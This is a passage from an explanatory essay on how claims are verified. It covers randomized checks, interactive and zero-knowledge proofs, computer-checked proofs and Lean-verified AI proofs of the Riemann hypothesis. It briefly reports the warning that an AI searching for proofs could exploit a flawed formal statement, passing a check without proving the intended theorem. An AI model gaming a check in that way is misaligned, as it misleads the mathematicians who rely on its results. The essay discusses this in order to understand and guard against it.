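The wrong entry is in the second column, so the half of the lists whose second number is 1 catch it. With larger matrices and several wrong entries, at least half of the lists still catch the error. This is because, for any wrong entry, we can sort the lists into pairs that differ only at that entry's column. The discrepancies that the two lists in a pair produce in that entry's row differ by exactly the size of its error. They can't both be zero, so at least one list in each pair catches the error. After *k* independent lists, the false-pass rate is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

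Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. Each of Freivalds's checks multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers three times, which takes about 300 million. Twenty checks take six billion and let a wrong answer through less than once in a million times.

This guarantee is better than the one for casting out nines, which always misses a swap of two digits. Freivalds's test has a chance of catching any error, because the checker chooses *x* at random, independently of the error. The checker must choose *x* after receiving *C*, or at least keep it secret, because a dishonest program that knew *x* in advance could easily construct a wrong matrix that passed.

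The same idea improves casting out nines. McConnell and colleagues describe a version that replaces 9 with a prime number picked at random from a large enough set. For example, checking with 7 would catch the error of the clerk who wrote 8,501 for 83 × 97. Both 83 and 97 leave remainder 6 when divided by 7, so their product should leave the same remainder as 36, which is 1, but 8,501 leaves 3.

### Interactive proofs

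Sometimes a person can check a claim only by questioning whoever makes it. In an *interactive proof*, a questioner with modest computing power asks random questions of an untrusted prover, who may have far more power. In a standard example, due to Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, the prover claims that two graphs are different, meaning that renaming the points of one cannot turn it into the other.

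It can be hard to decide whether two large graphs are isomorphic. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, prove the best general time limit so far. For graphs with *n* points, it is *n* raised to a power that grows in proportion to log *n*, so the limit eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*.

The procedure is easiest to follow with small graphs, such as a hexagon and a graph made of two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbors.

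- **Round 1.** The questioner tosses a coin where the prover can't see it. It lands heads, so she takes the hexagon, renames its points at random, and sends the prover the list of lines: 1–4, 4–2, 2–6, 6–3, 3–5, 5–1. The prover starts at 1 and passes through all six points before getting back, so he answers "hexagon".
- **Round 2.** This time the coin lands tails. She renames the points of the two triangles and sends 1–3, 3–6, 6–1, 2–4, 4–5, 5–2. The prover is back at 1 after three steps and answers "triangles".
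- **Later rounds.** She tosses the coin again and picks new names each time, and rejects the claim as soon as he gives a wrong answer.

Now suppose the prover is lying and both graphs are hexagons with different names for their points. A randomly renamed copy of one then looks exactly like a randomly renamed copy of the other, so he can't work out the coin flip from the list of lines, however much computing power he has. He has an even chance of guessing right in each round, so he answers *k* rounds correctly with probability 2⁻ᵏ. After 20 correct answers, the questioner knows that either the graphs differ or an event with less than a one in a million chance has happened.

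If she follows the rules, she learns nothing else from the conversation, including how the prover tells the graphs apart. She tossed the coin, so she knew each correct answer before he gave it and could have written the whole exchange herself. A questioner who broke the rules could instead send a third graph that she suspected was a copy of one of the two, and learn from the answer which one it matched. To prevent this, the full procedure makes her first show that she built her graph from one of the two, without revealing which.

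Shafi Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff had defined this kind of secrecy in the 1980s. In any interactive proof, an honest prover with a true claim almost always convinces the questioner, and no prover can convince her of a false claim except with a small probability. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, it must also be true that whenever the claim is true, the questioner could have produced a record of the conversation without the prover's help and in a reasonable amount of time, whatever strategy she uses. The invented records must have the same probabilities as the real ones, or at least be so similar that no feasible test can tell them apart.

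This is also why the record convinces nobody else. The questioner could have made up a list of 20 renamed graphs and 20 correct answers even if the two graphs were the same. She was convinced because she knew the prover answered without seeing the coin, and the record can't show that. Anyone else who wants the same assurance has to toss their own coin and question the prover again. A related proposal would have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge who could not work out the answer alone.

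*A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) describes written certificates that show whether two graphs have the same structure. A program can check these certificates at any time. To keep them short, the proof system leaves some of the harder computation to the checker.

### A published zero-knowledge proof

Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs that need no conversation between prover and checker. The prover publishes a file that anyone can check, and the guarantee depends on assumptions about what a dishonest prover could feasibly compute. Google used one in March 2026, after its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies with fewer resources than previously thought necessary. Babbush and Neven (2026) say in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities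 responsibly* that the aim was to let others verify the claim without showing attackers how to carry out the attack.

According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the paper that announced the result, the proof shows that the researchers have a quantum circuit, the equivalent of a program, that correctly performs a key step of the attack within stated limits on its size. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the principle with a program that adds two secret numbers and prints 5. A proof that the program ran correctly shows that somebody had two numbers that add up to 5, but not whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case the secret was the circuit. The program ran it on 9,024 random inputs, stopped if any output was wrong, and counted the circuit's operations and quantum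 bits (qubits). A circuit that was wrong on one input in 1,000 would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of passing.

Trail of Bits, a security company, then forged a proof that passed Google's check and appeared to beat Google's circuits on every measure. The proof put its circuit at 1,164 qubits, against 1,175 for the more compact of Google's two circuits, and at zero Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation, against at least 2.1 million. The circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. Google's program did not check that every instruction in the circuit was valid, and one kind of invalid instruction performed a Toffoli gate without adding to the count. The program also allowed an operation to erase a qubit, which the rules for such circuits forbid.

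The cryptography worked as intended in both cases. It proved that Google's program had run and what it had printed, but the program accepted invalid circuits. Google has since corrected it, and Trail of Bits says that Google's scientific claims are unaffected. Still, secrecy made the forgery harder to detect. Anyone who could read the forged circuit would have seen the invalid instructions, but someone with only the proof could not tell it from an honest one. A count of zero might have aroused suspicion, but a forger could have claimed a more believable number.

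The secret lasted about two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, describes how André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, matched the hidden circuits by combining ideas from papers that Google's researchers had already published. Gidney, who found the original improvement, now thinks they should simply have published it, partly because knowing that a solution exists can help others find it. A zero-knowledge proof can't prevent this, because it hides everything except the truth of the claim.

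### Do such tests give mathematical knowledge?

A composite number has less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of passing 50 rounds of the Miller-Rabin test, but mathematicians would not normally publish such a result as a proof that a number is prime. In 1997 the philosopher Don Fallis argued that they have no good epistemic reason for refusing, meaning no good reason connected with finding truths and avoiding errors.

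His main example was a test that uses DNA to look for a route through a graph that visits every point exactly once. A chemist makes many copies of short strands that represent the points and the lines, designed to join only where the graph allows. She mixes them in a tube and keeps only the joined strands that have the right length and include every point. She can read a route off any strand that remains. If none remain, there is almost certainly no such route, and starting with more copies makes this more certain. The test therefore gives strong evidence for the kind of negative answer that often has no short certificate.

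Fallis considered what deductive proofs might have that such tests lack, and rejected each candidate in turn:

- **Certainty.** Long proofs contain mistakes too, and journals sometimes have to withdraw them. When Fallis wrote, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a family of algebraic structures, was spread over hundreds of papers and books, and it was much more likely to contain an invalid step than a good primality test is to fail.
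- **Certainty if nobody has made a mistake.** A random test can give a wrong answer even when everyone does their job properly. But mathematicians also accept proofs with gaps, which don't offer this guarantee either. In 1931 Gödel published only a sketch of the proof of his second incompleteness theorem, and the first detailed proof appeared eight years later.
- **Understanding.** Fallis thought that this was nice to have but not required, since mathematicians publish the first proof of an interesting theorem even if it explains very little.

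Fallis (2002), in *Response to "What Is the Goal of Proof?"*, concluded only that there may be no epistemic aim that explains the practice.

Another possible objection is that high probability isn't knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be 99.9999% sure that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that they know it will. Easwaran points out that the ticket holder would have the same evidence if the ticket were going to win, whereas a composite number would almost certainly have failed the test. He thinks this puts the tester in a better position than the ticket holder, and perhaps in a position to know.

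Easwaran accepts Fallis's arguments for the sake of discussion but proposes a property that Fallis had missed, which he calls *transferability*. A proof is transferable if a competent reader can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Random tests aren't transferable. Suppose an author reports that 91 passed six rounds of Miller-Rabin, with bases 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 22. Every calculation would be correct, and a composite number has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing with six random bases. But 91 is 7 × 13, and these bases are among the few for which it passes the test. A reader can repeat all the arithmetic and still not know whether the author chose the bases at random.

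Easwaran argues that making everyone use the same list of bases, taken for example from the digits of π, would not fix this, because an author could then choose the number to suit the bases. If an argument needs only one prime from a large set, the author could search the set for a composite number that passes the test. Readers could rerun the test with their own random bases, but Easwaran says they would then be following different steps, so the author's proof itself would not have transferred.

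Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, rejects this last step. If a paper states that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader will cross-multiply to get 39 and 40, and another will compare decimals. Nobody thinks the proof has failed to transfer because the readers checked it differently. Requiring instead that readers be convinced by thought alone, without running a test, assumes that deduction is superior, which is the point at issue. Jackson's example is the claim that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime, "as the reader can verify" by running Miller-Rabin for as many rounds as they like. Such a paper gives readers a claim and a way to confirm it. The bases the author used are part of the history of the work, like the order in which the author proved the lemmas.

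For primality, Jackson seems to be right. A reader who doubts that 91 is prime can pick a few bases at random and will very probably find one that shows it is composite, without trusting anybody. The reader doesn't need the author's list, which Easwaran's example shows is poor evidence. Easwaran also grants that random tests are reproducible in the way that good experiments are, and that insisting on transferability gains a little quality but loses much more knowledge. He offers transferability mainly as a description of what mathematicians do, and leaves open whether they should insist on it. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, acknowledges that Easwaran found a gap in his argument, which had considered only what individual mathematicians want from a proof and not what they need as a community.

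Easwaran's worry has more force when readers can't easily repeat the test. Few mathematicians could repeat the DNA experiment, and anyone who wants to repeat an interactive proof needs the prover's cooperation. If the prover refuses, the original questioner may be the only person with good grounds for believing the result.

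## Proofs too long for anyone to read

A deductive proof is supposed to convince any competent reader who considers its steps, but some proofs have more steps than anyone could read in a lifetime. Philosophers call a proof *surveyable* if a competent person can read it through and check it. Since 1976 mathematicians have accepted several theorems whose proofs nobody could survey, starting with the four-color theorem.

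### The four-color theorem

Four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries have different colors. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a corner do not count as neighbors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this theorem in 1976 by reducing it to a finite number of cases and having a computer check them.

Suppose the theorem is false, and take a map that needs five colors and has as few countries as possible. If one of its countries had only three neighbors, we could merge that country into one of them. The new map would have fewer countries, so four colors would be enough for it. We could then put the country back and give it a color that none of its three neighbors has. The original map would then need only four colors, so it can't contain a country with three neighbors. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries *reducible*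 if, like this one, it can't occur in the smallest map that needs five colors.

A slightly longer argument shows that a country with four neighbors is reducible too. By Euler's formula, a map with *n* countries has at most 3*n* − 6 pairs of neighbors, so the countries average fewer than six neighbors and at least one has five or fewer. The proof would therefore be finished if a country with five neighbors were also known to be reducible. But nobody has found a valid direct argument for five neighbors, and the one Alfred Kempe published in 1879 contains a mistake. Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbors by a list of nearly 2,000 larger arrangements, called configurations. They showed that the smallest map needing five colors must contain at least one of them. If all of them are reducible, there is no such map.

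The computer had to show that they are. Each configuration sits inside a ring of up to 14 countries. In the simplest case, the program went through every coloring of the ring and tested whether it could be continued inward, or whether swapping two colors along a chain of countries would produce one that could. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colorings, counting those that differ only in the names of the colors as one. The whole computation took more than 1,000 hours.

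The part Appel and Haken did by hand was also hard to check, because the argument that their list covers every case filled hundreds of pages. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof in the 1990s, soon gave up, and wrote their own, which needs only 633 configurations but still relies on a computer.

### Does a computer proof make mathematics empirical?

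Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Philosophers had usually treated mathematical knowledge as *a priori*, or justified by reasoning and not by observation. But nobody had reasoned through the cases in the four-color proof. People believed that the configurations were reducible because of a computer's output, which they trusted partly because of what they knew about the machine's circuits and computers' past performance. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rests partly on a well-designed experiment.

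Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician. Simon begins by publishing ordinary proofs, and his colleagues admire him so much that they eventually let him justify difficult steps with the words "Simon says". In Tymoczko's view, mathematicians who cite a computer also appeal to an authority, although they have better evidence for the computer's reliability than the Martians have for Simon's.

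Human proofs can arguably be unsurveyable too. According to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, no referee ever read the whole original proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. This weakens Tymoczko's contrast but does not remove it, because every part of that proof had at least been thought through by its author.

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge argues against the assumption that relying on a machine makes knowledge empirical. A mathematician who works through a long proof on paper relies on eyesight and on memory of earlier lines. If these counted as evidence for the theorem, almost no mathematics would be a priori. Burge holds that they only make the reasoning possible and are not part of its justification. He applies the same view to relying on other people and on computers. He thinks we are entitled to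 accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless we have reason to doubt it, because intelligible statements normally come from a source that reasons. In his view, a computer's output can pass on a priori knowledge in the same way.

Tymoczko and Burge therefore disagree about whether the computer's reliability is a *premise* of the argument for the theorem or only a background condition that must hold. Burge's entitlement lapses when there is a reason for doubt, and in 1976 there were several, since the program was long and new, and hardly anyone but the people who wrote it had used it.

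Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey apply Burge's view to current AI in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). They agree with him that Appel and Haken's program can give a priori knowledge, because it automated reasoning that a person could in principle have done. A neural network's output that a theorem is true does not give a priori knowledge in the same way, because nobody can say that the network's internal workings are steps of mathematical reasoning. They argue that attaching a proof checker solves this problem. If the checker automates the way people check proofs, a successful check can give a priori knowledge of the theorem, even when the network is opaque and the proof is too long to survey.

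This seems right about the network. It doesn't settle which faults could make the checker approve a false theorem, because that depends on how the checker works.

### How a kernel checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is software in which people or programs write out every step of a proof for a machine to check. Lean and Coq are two examples. The part that accepts or rejects each step is a small program called the *kernel*. Here is a complete proof in Lean:

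```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (f : P → Q) (g : Q → R) (p : P) : R :=
  have q : Q := f p
  g q
```

*P*, *Q* and *R* can be any propositions. For example, *P* could be "this number is a multiple of 4", *Q* "this number is even" and *R* "the square of this number is even". Lean treats a proof that *P* implies *Q* as a procedure that turns any proof of *P* into a proof of *Q*. The first line supplies such a procedure, *f*, along with a similar one, *g*, from *Q* to *R*, and a proof *p* of *P*. The claim to be proved, *R*, comes after the last colon.

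The second line applies *f* to *p*. The kernel confirms that *f* takes a proof of *P* and that *p* is one, and records the result, *q*, as a proof of *Q*. The third line applies *g* to *q*, which gives a proof of *R*. That matches the claim in the first line, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the last line were "g p", the kernel would reject it, because *g* needs a proof of *Q* and *p* is a proof of *P*. These checks don't depend on what the propositions are about. A longer proof has more steps and a few more kinds of step, but the kernel checks each one in the same mechanical way.

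A formal proof is therefore a certificate, and the kernel is its checker. The proof's author, human or machine, can be careless, opaque or dishonest, because the kernel should reject any bad step. With a special-purpose program like Appel and Haken's, by contrast, a mistake in the code that swaps colors could have led them to count a configuration as reducible when it wasn't. A kernel contains nothing about maps, and people use the same one for thousands of unrelated theorems, so many of them have a reason to look for its mistakes. It is also small enough for other programmers to write their own versions. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends exporting a Lean proof and running it through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. A public comparison of Lean checkers now lists 36.

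Georges Gonthier used Coq to settle the doubts about the four-color theorem in 2005. He still needed a program to test the 633 configurations, but he wrote it inside Coq and proved that any configuration it reports as reducible is reducible. Coq's kernel then ran the program. Gonthier's proof also covers the part of the argument that earlier mathematicians had done by hand, so a reader no longer has to trust that they checked it carefully or that their programs were correct.

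### Spheres and triangles

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. The proof consisted of some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. Fukui recounts that a panel of referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years and could say only that they were "99% certain" it was correct. They had not been able to check all the computations.

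A 99% chance of being right would be enough for many purposes, but mathematicians use theorems to prove other theorems. If a theorem relied on 50 results that each had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 were right would be about 61%.

Hales began a project called Flyspeck in 2003, while the referees were still stuck, to write the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check. The referees' remaining doubt was about the kind of work that a proof assistant's kernel does well. One part of the proof requires many linear programming calculations. Hales and his colleagues had ordinary software do these and print multipliers that prove each answer, and a proof assistant checked the multipliers. They published a list of errors in the original proof along the way and finished in August 2014.

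The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem led to a much longer proof. It asks whether we can color the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers of the same color satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The certificate for 7,824 is a list of colors, but for 7,825 they had to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colorings, a number with 2,356 digits. Their program split the problem into about a million smaller ones and produced a 200-terabyte step-by-step proof that none of them has a solution, similar to the resolution proofs described earlier. Luís Cruz-Filipe, João Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp later checked the proof with a program they had proved correct in Coq.

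We can explain a little of the result. The number 7,825 is the longest side of seven right-angled triangles with whole-number sides, for example 625² + 7,800² = 7,825². It can't be red if the two shorter sides of one of these triangles are both red, or blue if the two shorter sides of another are both blue. Since 7,825 can't be either color, every successful coloring of the numbers up to 7,824 must make the shorter sides both red in at least one of the seven triangles and both blue in at least one other. The 200-terabyte proof shows that this always happens, but nobody knows why.

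### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to every complex number *s* except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all those other points have real part ½, which is now called the Riemann hypothesis. The positions of these points determine how irregularly the prime numbers occur.

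Jeffrey Lagarias found a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis that doesn't involve complex numbers. The hypothesis is true exactly if, for every positive whole number *n*, the divisors of *n* add up to at most *H* + *e*ᴴ ln *H*, where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.32. Testing more numbers could refute the statement but never prove it.

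On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files totaling 17,374,215 lines, with no paper. In a four-page note, Fukui reports, Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument and did not want to post an enormous document that nobody could read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

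The files prove five theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four results about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, started checking them the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these times:

| November 20 (UTC) | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compiling all the files | No errors |
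| About 18:17 | Running every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | No rejections |
| 19:05 | nanoda, a separately written kernel | Accepted the proof after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche, a checker with its own proof of correctness | Accepted the proof after 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | Comparing the five theorems with separately stored statements | All five matched |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean, another separate checker | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a time limit |

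Sutherland also listed the axioms the theorems depend on and found only the three that Lean's users normally assume. This matters because a proof could otherwise assume what it claims to prove. He published the 62-gigabyte exported proof so that others could repeat the checks without compiling anything.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on Alpöge's original files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all the checks finished without errors on November 21. The same day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the theorem and its proof are correct. According to the joint statement, dozens of people had by then compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof. Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main library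 of mathematics, had written and vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis before Alpöge's proof existed, and two separate tools confirmed that he had proved that formal statement. The communities organized their certificate around four questions that Kevin Buzzard had set out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before Alpöge's release.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process, in which people read it, doubt it, simplify it and use it. They thought formal verification could not replace this process. Fukui thinks they were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the process would lead. In November the social part was largely strangers running the same checks on different machines and comparing the results.

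### An objection to the proof

A critic named Nielsen found that a condition in the files, meant to describe some geometry, was just the constant "True", so anything would satisfy it. Nielsen concluded that Alpöge had proved only a tautology. To test this, Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the files, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. Schiller then traced everything that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis refers to, directly or indirectly, and found 1,478,219 items, including about 1.2 million theorems.

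Nielsen was right that the proof passes through the empty condition, but Schiller found no place where the proof uses any information from it. Schiller also explains with small examples why an empty condition does no harm. If we add "True" and "2 = 2" as extra lines to the three-line proof above, they contribute nothing, and *g* applied to *q* still proves *R*. If a proof did need some geometric fact, "True" could not supply it, and the kernel would reject the step that relied on that fact.

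The objection would be a good one against an explanation, because a reader who wants to know why the hypothesis holds would reasonably be puzzled by a condition that is called geometric but involves no geometry. For a proof that a kernel has checked, the objection shows only that some names in the files are misleading.

### A shorter proof

On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day, and six kernels accepted it.

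At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, every day, reading the original would take more than 16 years. The compact edition would take less than a month. A patient reader could finish it, but might follow each line without seeing why the argument works. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one because steps that are short for a kernel can be hard for a person to follow.

Alpöge's original is not the longest formal proof. A month before its release, de Moura (2026) mentioned in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* a library of more than 50 million lines for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem.

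### What people can explain so far

On the day of Alpöge's release, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. A proof about the Euler equations for fluids came first because it had both a readable paper and a Lean version. A proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations came second, with a paper that people could technically read but that still needed proper writing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean.

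A proof written for people can also take a long time to assess. On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that readers using AI models told Vakil of problems in it within about eight hours.

The outline of Alpöge's argument became clear fairly quickly. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. The estimate limits how far a certain sum over the primes can rise above its expected value. A zero in the wrong place would repeatedly push the sum over that limit, so there can be no such zero.

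Rubinstein wrote a longer working guide with the help of several AI models. Its second version, dated November 22, has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow the guide's argument from the inequality to the theorem, but still has to rely on the Lean proof for the inequality.

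Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, sets out to fill this gap. The preprint follows Sernau's shorter version, runs to almost 700 pages and does not rely on the Lean files for any step. Its central idea is to estimate the same quantity, a determinant, from above and from below. Leaving out a small correction, the two estimates combine into

*A* − 3*L* − 2*I* ≤ *A* − *mR* + *L*.

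Here *R* measures how far the sum over primes up to *x* exceeds its expected value, and *L* and *I* are error terms. The number *m*, which is at least √*x*, is the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which strengthens the estimate a little. The large quantity *A* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves *mR* ≤ 4*L* + 2*I*. Since *m* is large and the errors are comparatively small, *R* must be small. Fukui credits Claude with the decisive suggestion of making the chain about √*x* steps long.

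Most of Liu's pages prove that the two estimates hold. A mistake in those pages would affect only the written account, and the theorem would still stand on the Lean proof. By contrast, after Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians spent years writing out his argument in full, and the community also used their accounts to check it.

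Work on a shorter explanation continues. Three days after the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open collaboration whose goals include a human-readable proof. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, December 2, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one arithmetic bound unproved.

Mathematicians have already begun to extend the argument to new cases, which is a sign that they understand it. Liu reports that on November 29 two preprints, one by Liu and one by the company Axiom Math, used the same determinant strategy to extend the hypothesis to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems. But Liu acknowledges help with the reasoning from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it is hard to tell how much of the idea a person could yet apply alone.

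## What a passed proof check leaves open

A kernel can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. Someone who reads that a theorem is "checked in Lean" usually wants to know something else, namely whether the theorem in the paper is true. Before drawing that conclusion, particularly if an AI wrote the code, they should answer the four questions that Kevin Buzzard set out on his blog Xena:

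1. Does the formal statement say the same thing as the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that formal statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard's main example is a collection of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code covers only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard had no reason to think that the other papers would fail his tests, but as of mid-November nobody had run the tests systematically.

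OpenAI's December papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also make a claim that their Lean code does not cover. The conjecture says that a space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere must also have the same smooth structure, the structure that lets people do calculus on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Readers have to rely on the papers themselves for the further claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

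### Does the statement say what people meant?

A formal statement can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. It looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would accept a disproof, and someone who had not read the statement carefully might then claim that Fermat was wrong.

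A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis nearly had the same problem. The zeta function has no value at 1. Functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so by convention 1/0 is 0. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) explain that one step of their definition of zeta subtracts 1/(1 − *s*). At *s* = 1 this step subtracts 0, so zeta gets an arbitrary value there. Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis said that, apart from the negative even integers, zeta is zero only at points with real part ½. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

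Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg spotted the danger. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that the number is ½(γ − ln 4π), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. This is about −0.98, so the statement was right after all. They warn that an AI searching for proofs could exploit such an oversight, and mathematicians might then believe it had settled a conjecture when it had settled a much easier one.

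Another example comes from Flyspeck, the very careful project that formalized Thomas Hales's proof about packing spheres. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, recount a detail that Scharf noticed in 2017. Hales had proved that spheres fill at most a fraction π/√18 + *c*/*r* of a ball of radius *r*, where π/√18 is about 0.74. His version lets *c* differ between packings, but the intended version has a single *c* for all of them. Formally, the two differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a *c*".

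Suppose *c* is 10 for one packing and 10,000 for another. In a ball of radius 1,000, the limit is about 75% for the first packing and over 1,000% for the second, which is useless because density can't exceed 100% anyway. The weaker version still implies the Kepler conjecture as usually stated, because *c*/*r* approaches zero for any one packing as the ball grows. But it doesn't establish how large a ball has to be for the limit to be useful for every packing.

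These statements were short enough for an expert to read in minutes. It helps if a statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, a library with more than 700 contributors (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Mathlib doesn't yet have the definitions for many theorems. Buzzard reports that formally stating the Hodge conjecture, without proving it, took more than 10,000 lines of new code.

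The company Axiom Math stated the classification of finite simple groups using about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof check should catch a wrong definition that leaves a real simple group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and the kernel should reject any proof. But a definition that is too broad would only make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence that the definitions are narrow enough.

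### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer, writing about programs in 1988, argued that no formal check can show that a formal statement matches something informal. A proof can relate a program to a specification, but it can't relate either to the behavior of a physical machine, because the machine isn't a formal object.

Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to mathematics. Suppose we want a computer to check that a formal statement *S* means the same as an informal question *Q*. The computer can compare *S* only with another formal text, so someone first has to write *Q* formally, as *S*′. We then have to check that *S*′ means the same as *Q*, which is the problem we started with. Eventually someone has to read a formal statement and judge whether it means what they intended.

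This seems right, but there can still be a lot of evidence, short of proof, that a definition is correct. Loeffler and Stoll proved in Lean that the zeta function they defined equals π²/6 at 2 and satisfies Euler's product formula, as the Riemann zeta function does. A wrong definition would probably fail tests like these.

Fetzer's argument shows that the final judgment is not a derivation, but it doesn't show who has to make it, so Kallel and El Louadi's further conclusion that only a human expert can make it doesn't follow. An AI can also read a statement and give a fallible opinion. *The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by an AI model, gives a small example. The site had 26 Lean files supporting its pages, and six kernels accepted all of them. AI agents then compared the site's sentences with the formal statements and found thirteen that claimed more than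 the files proved.

### The unit-distance and Connes counterexamples

Two results from OpenAI show how much this judgment can vary. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For four points the maximum is five, reached when the points form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Mathematicians expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than *n* when *n* is large. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements with far more pairs.

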